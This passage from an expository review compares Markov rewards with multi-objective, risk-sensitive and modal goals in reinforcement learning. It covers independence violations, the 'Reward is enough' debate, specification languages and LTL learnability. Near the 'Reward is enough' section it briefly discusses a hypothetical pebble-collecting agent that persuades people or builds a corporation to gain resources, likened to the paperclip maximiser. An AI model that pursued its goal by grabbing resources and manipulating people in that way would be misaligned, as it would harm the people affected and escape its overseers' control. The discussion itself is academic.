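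Hamidi and Deacon's argument about independence is stronger. An animal has to keep its temperature, acidity and other variables within limits or it may die. They argue that such needs are constraints to satisfy rather than quantities to maximise. They concede that having several needs doesn't by itself rule out a scalar reward, because a fixed formula can combine them and the state can record which is currently most urgent. But a goal such as gathering food while keeping the average risk below a fixed level can violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues had also shown for constrained problems in general.

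Hamidi and Deacon add evidence from neuroscience that individual dopamine neurons respond to different features of an outcome instead of all carrying the same reward signal. This is relevant to how brains learn, but it doesn't show what form an animal's goals have. A brain could use many signals to pursue a goal that one number describes, just as a designer can add shaping rewards without changing the task.

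## Goals that involve risk, several objectives or memory

Markov rewards cannot express several common kinds of goal, including limits on average risk like the one Hamidi and Deacon ascribe to foraging animals. Skalse and Abate study three broad classes of goal: those with several objectives, those that involve caution about risk, and those about what an agent could do. They ask whether a Markov reward can rank all policies correctly, including randomised ones, with the original states and fixed γ.

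### Several objectives

When each objective has its own reward function, the designer needs a rule that ranks policies by their expected returns under these rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that if any Markov reward produces the same ranking as the rule, a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. The result resembles Harsanyi's theorem but covers only the lotteries that policies can produce in a given environment. It implies that no Markov reward can reproduce the rankings given by worst-case rules, strict priorities or thresholds, except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets every threshold.

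To illustrate a worst-case rule, suppose a robot serves either Ann or Bob at each step. The person served receives a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| Policy | Ann's expected return | Bob's expected return | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| always serve Ann | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| always serve Bob | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| flip a fair coin at each step | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The rule ranks the coin first, but under any weighted sum the coin's value is the average of the other two, so it can't be higher than both.

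A strict priority puts one objective first and uses the next only to break ties. Suppose a slow route scores 0 for both safety and speed, a fast route scores 1 for speed only, and a guarded route scores 1 for safety only. A robot that takes the guarded route once in a million trips, and otherwise the slow one, has an expected safety score of 0.000001. If safety has strict priority, this policy ranks above always taking the fast route. A weighted sum of the two scores gives the same ranking only if safety's weight is over a million times that of speed. If the robot takes the guarded route even less often, the weight must be even larger, so no finite weight is enough for all cases.

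This proof depends on randomised policies. An environment with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many deterministic policies, so a large enough weight on safety ranks them all correctly. The weight may need to be very large, which could make differences in speed hard for the agent to learn.

A threshold rule ranks policies by how many objectives reach a required level. A tiny improvement can change a policy's rank if it crosses a threshold, while a large improvement that stays below the threshold has no effect. A weighted sum can't produce this pattern, because it changes in proportion to the size of each improvement.

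### When a constraint breaks independence

Bowling and colleagues use a constrained goal to show which axiom such rules can violate. A hypothetical courier firm, for example, might want to maximize average profit while keeping its average safety margin at or above zero.

| Route | Profit | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| fast | 4 | −1 |
| scenic | 2 | −1 |
| slow | 0 | 1 |

Option A is a coin flip between the scenic and slow routes. Option B is the fast route for certain.

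| Option | Average profit | Average margin | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | yes |
| B | 4 | −1 | no |
| even chance of A or the slow route | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| even chance of B or the slow route | 2 | 0 | yes |

The firm prefers A to B, but it prefers the mixture with B to the mixture with A. This reversal violates the independence axiom, because both mixtures add the same thing in the same proportion.

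Adding a weighted safety term to the reward doesn't solve the problem. If the reward is profit plus w times the margin, the fast route is worth 4 − w and the slow route is worth w. The agent always drives fast when w is below 2 and always drives slowly when w is above 2. At w = 2 the two routes are equally good, so the reward doesn't favor the even mixture, which is the best allowed policy, over any other mixture.

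In this case it seems better for the firm to revise the goal than to give up the axiom. Suppose it flips the coin and the result is B. The van is now certain to take the fast route, which on its own breaks the rule. The firm can justify the trip only by counting the slow drive that would have happened if the coin had landed the other way, and a pedestrian on the fast route gains nothing from that drive.

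If the firm instead has a thousand vans and the law limits the fleet's total emissions, the clean trips actually happen and offset the dirty ones. But a limit on a real total doesn't require giving up independence, because the firm can score each possible history of the whole fleet by its profit and whether it stayed within the limit. A constraint on averages is then a convenient approximation, and designers may find it easier to set a limit than to choose a penalty for emissions.

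### Caution about risk

In an example from Skalse and Abate, someone prefers a policy that always earns 5 over a policy that earns 11 or 0 with equal probability, although the gamble's average is 5.5. Economists usually model this with a utility function that rises more slowly as the total grows, such as the square root. With the square root, the sure 5 has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.66.

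This preference satisfies all four vNM axioms, but it is difficult to express as a sum of rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that when γ is at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order have returns that differ only by a positive affine transformation. So no Markov reward can have a return equal to the square root or logarithm of a nontrivial Markov reward's return. They don't know whether the result holds for γ below 0.5, but designers rarely use values that low.

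However, caution can depend on past earnings. If the person in the example already has 100, the sure 5 gives a utility of √105, or about 10.25, while the gamble gives an average utility of about 10.27. The person should now take the gamble, although the options are the same as before.

The theorem's conditions matter because a Markov reward can produce any transformation of the return in a tree-shaped environment, where each state has only one possible past. Skalse and Abate object that the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to write such a reward, and that the reward would be wrong in other environments.

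The theorem also assumes a fixed discount, but a variable discount can express one standard form of risk aversion that a fixed discount can't. For example, suppose an undiscounted total G has utility 1 − e^(−0.2G), so that an agent's caution doesn't depend on how much it has already earned. If r is the original reward for a step, a Markov reward of 1 − e^(−0.2r) with a discount of e^(−0.2r) gives exactly this utility. A step that earns 5 then gets a reward of 0.63 and a discount of 0.37.

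Some cautious goals also violate independence. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that maximises its average total reward minus a penalty for variance. It first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. With a large enough penalty, it should choose whichever it did not receive, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and propose adding the first reward to the state.

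This makes it possible to reward the best policy, but it doesn't make the variance penalty an expected utility. With a penalty of three times the variance, a sure 1 is better than a sure 0, but a fair coin flip between them scores 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25, which ranks below a sure 0. The agent would therefore refuse a free lottery ticket. Here, too, the goal should change. A utility such as the square root expresses caution without making the agent refuse the ticket.

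### What an agent could do

The instruction "always be able to return to the start" requires only that a robot could return, which depends on the environment's transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate call such goals modal, from the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary. They prove that in any one environment, some Markov reward ranks policies as the modal goal does. But no single Markov reward does so in every environment, unless the goal's dependence on the transitions makes no real difference.

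For example, suppose a door locks behind a cleaning robot in one house but not in another. The reward should penalize going through the door only in the first house, although the state and action are the same in both. A designer who knows the houses can write a separate reward for each, but Skalse and Abate argue that this defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let agents pursue tasks in environments that nobody has mapped.

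They also see a safety benefit in modal goals. A robot trained in simulation may underestimate some real-world dangers. If it avoids states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe state, as well as the unsafe states themselves, it has a margin for such errors.

Modal goals conflict with the assumption that goals are preferences over histories. "Went through the door and cleaned the kitchen" is the same history in a house where the door locks behind the robot and in one where it doesn't, but it is acceptable only in the second. A designer can sometimes get a similar effect with an ordinary reward. For example, a robot that is called back at random times and loses points whenever it fails to arrive has a reason to avoid doors that lock. But it may still risk getting stuck if the reward for cleaning is high enough.

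### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argue that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They write that a single number can represent a weighted mix of several objectives, different trade-offs between the present and the future, and a preference for seeking or avoiding risk. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues quote this passage and reply that many goals need several separate rewards.

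The theorems support part of each position. A scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, but a Markov reward can't represent any other combinations. A scalar reward can represent risk aversion in general only if it may depend on past earnings. Silver and colleagues define reward as a scalar observation. That definition alone doesn't require reward to be Markov, so their claim about risk is easier to defend than a claim that Markov rewards on any given set of states are enough.

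Silver and colleagues also argue that a solution to the general problem covers special cases such as multi-objective learning. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, since a method for any number of rewards also works for one. They are right about what can be expressed, but this doesn't show that the more general methods learn equally well.

A more practical argument for separate rewards is that priorities change. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost immediately when its designer changes their importance, while an agent trained only on a combined score has to learn again. Separate objectives also make decisions easier to review. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory. If the control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production, it can detect that the trade-off is new and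 leave the decision to a person, or try to shut down safely if it can't reach anyone.

Vamplew and colleagues also think separate objectives would make general AI systems safer. Silver and colleagues describe an agent that collects round pebbles and might learn to use tools, persuade people or build a corporation to get more of them. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent uses up all available resources to make paperclips. A separate reward for safety would help only if the designer thought to include it and combined it sensibly with the others. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that several objectives don't guarantee control over a superhuman system.

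### Adding memory to the state

The main defence of Markov rewards is that a designer can add to the state any information the reward depends on. For example, suppose a person receives two undiscounted payments of 4, and their utility is the square root of the total.

| Total so far | Payment | Utility before | Utility after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2.83 | 0.83 |

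The two payments are equal but have different rewards. The reward is Markov once the state includes the running total. If the person discounts payments, the state must also include the number of steps so far, because later payments add less to the total.

Adding memory to the state makes a Markov reward possible for any goal that scores each complete history and averages the scores, but not for rules that apply to the averages themselves. Suppose the robot that serves Ann and Bob flips a coin once and then serves the winner for ever. Each person has an expected return of 5, but the loser always gets 0. The average of the lower return is therefore 0, while the lower of the two average returns is 5. A Markov reward can express the goal of maximising the average of the lower return if the state records both running totals and the time. No amount of memory helps if the designer wants to maximise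 the lower average, because the theorem on several objectives applies to the enlarged state too.

A record of the past isn't enough to express modal goals either. The cleaning robot's state would need to include whether the door locks, which the robot may not know until it has gone through.

Even where memory works, it can greatly increase the number of states. For the patrol robot that should visit every room once, 10 rooms mean 1,024 possible sets of visited rooms, so combining them with the robot's position gives up to 10,240 states. With 20 rooms, there are about 21 million. An agent that learns a separate value for each state needs experience of every state that matters. A neural network can generalise between similar states, but its errors in one can spread to others.

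Memory also makes it harder to infer rewards from people's behaviour. If someone refuses a gamble when poor and accepts it when rich, the choices will look inconsistent to a learner that doesn't record wealth, and it may treat them as mistakes. But if the learner records the entire history, no state occurs twice within a trajectory, and almost any behaviour becomes compatible with some reward. The learner has to identify which parts of the past matter to the person, and the person's behaviour may not show which ones do.

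### Richer ways to state a goal

Designers can also state goals in a language that has memory or several objectives built in. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 such languages and other ways of stating goals. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every policy ordering the other can. Four of the 17 illustrate the differences.

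| Language | How it states a goal | A goal it can express | A goal it can't always express |
|---|---|---|---|
| reward machine | a finite set of memory states, each change of which selects a reward function | fetch coffee, then deliver it | reach the exit eventually, no matter when |
| linear temporal logic | a formula that is true or false of each trajectory | reach the exit eventually, no matter when | rank three fixed routes from best to worst |
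| function of the return | the average of a score for each total | the square root of total earnings | reach the exit with a probability of at least one half, with no credit for more |
| function of several expected returns | a score for the averages | raise the lower of two people's average returns | some strict priorities |

A robot next to an exit shows how discounted rewards and temporal logic differ. Suppose the goal is to leave eventually, and the robot leaves with probability ε at each step. Every policy with ε above zero meets the goal with probability 1, so these policies are equally good, while the policy with ε = 0 never leaves. The value of a policy under a discounted reward changes continuously with ε, so if all the policies with ε above zero have the same value, the policy with ε = 0 must have that value too. A discounted reward therefore cannot rank these policies as the goal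 does. The same holds for reward machines, which also discount.

Strict priorities need a vector of rewards and an ordering of the vectors, because a single score can't always represent such an ordering. These goals also need specialised learning algorithms. When the combined score changes smoothly with the expected returns, Skalse and Abate suggest adjusting the policy in the direction that most improves that score.

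The agent can also learn the whole distribution of its return instead of only the average. If the state includes the running total of reward, the agent can compare actions by the final totals they make likely and, for example, aim to improve its worst outcomes. It has to estimate many probabilities for each action instead of one value. Subramani and colleagues prove that objectives that score the distribution over trajectories, which include all objectives that score the return distribution, are exactly as expressive as objectives that score several expected returns.

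Some of these equivalences have little practical use. To match every score of the distribution over trajectories, the designer may need a separate reward function for each combination of state, action and next state. On the grid with 10,000 cells and four moves, that means 400 million functions. Subramani and colleagues prove that a function of a single return can express any scoring of trajectories, but their proof works by making the return encode the whole trajectory. The comparison covers only memoryless policies and doesn't assess how hard each kind of goal is to optimise. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive languages are intractable in general.

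### What a learner can no longer guarantee

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) identify the temporal logic formulas for which an algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with high probability. The guarantee must hold with an amount of experience that can depend on the size of the environment, the desired accuracy and the desired confidence, but not on unknown transition probabilities. They prove that this is possible exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a trajectory satisfies the formula. "Stay upright for 100 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the exit" and "never enter the trap" don't.

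Their explanation uses two environments. In one, each pull of the left-hand lever opens an exit with probability p, and each pull of the right-hand lever opens a trap with probability p. In the other, the levers are reversed. A pull that opens neither has no effect, and both the exit and the trap are permanent. An agent that always pulls the exit lever eventually reaches the exit with probability 1, while an agent that always pulls the trap lever never reaches it.

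If p is one in a million, an agent that makes 10,000 pulls has only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing either door open. If it sees neither open, it has to guess. Under Yang and colleagues' bound, the agent needs at least 1.6 million pulls for 90 per cent confidence. A smaller p requires more, so no fixed number of pulls is enough for every environment. In their tests, existing algorithms also needed more experience as p fell.

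A discounted reward avoids this problem by making the mistake less important. With a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and γ = 0.99, even the correct lever has a value of only about 0.0001 when p is one in a million, so an agent that picks the wrong lever is still very close to optimal. The guarantee for discounted rewards therefore holds partly because discounting gives little weight to the distant future, which may not be what the designer wants.

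Yang and colleagues list several ways to recover a guarantee. The designer can set a deadline or supply a minimum value for the transition probabilities. An algorithm can also output how far from optimal its policy might be, though in the worst case this output is uninformative.

### Recent tools

*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) uses a finite-horizon part of temporal logic in which designers combine instructions to reach some states while avoiding others. Its system, AutoSpec, turns the instructions into a graph of smaller tasks and looks for any the agent fails to learn. It then tries four changes in turn: narrowing the target or safe region, adding a waypoint, narrowing the region where the task starts, and finding another route.

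In one example, an agent has to cross nine rooms by way of a middle region that contains a trap. AutoSpec revises the region to exclude the trap, based on the agent's failed attempts. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any trajectory that satisfies the revised instructions also satisfies the original ones, and their experiments show that existing algorithms can then learn harder tasks. The proof doesn't guarantee that the revised instructions include something the designer wanted but left out of the original ones.

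Subramani and colleagues point out that most methods that learn goals from people still fit a Markov reward. Drago and colleagues extend preference-based learning to several objectives by allowing four answers: the first trajectory is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Each trajectory has a utility for each objective, and the probability of each answer depends on the differences between these utilities. "Incomparable" becomes more likely as the objectives disagree more strongly.

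Suppose the objectives are speed and safety, and the model's three other parameters are 1 for sensitivity to conflict, 1 for the tendency to answer "equal" and 0 for the tendency to answer "incomparable". If the first trajectory is better by 3 on both objectives, the model gives the answer "first" a probability of 84 per cent. If the first trajectory is better by 3 on speed but worse by 3 on safety, the model gives "incomparable" a probability of 94 per cent.

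Allowing the answer "incomparable" makes learning harder. This answer should be likely when the first trajectory is much faster but less safe, or much safer but slower. Halfway between these cases, the trajectories are equal on both objectives, and "incomparable" should be unlikely. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with two or more objectives can behave sensibly in all such extreme cases and also have a convex loss, which would have no local minima worse than the global minimum. A learner may therefore settle on utilities that fit the answers less well than others would.

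The designer also has to specify the number of objectives in advance. Even if the learner recovers the utilities, there is usually no single best policy, so someone still has to choose from the set of policies that no other policy beats on every objective.
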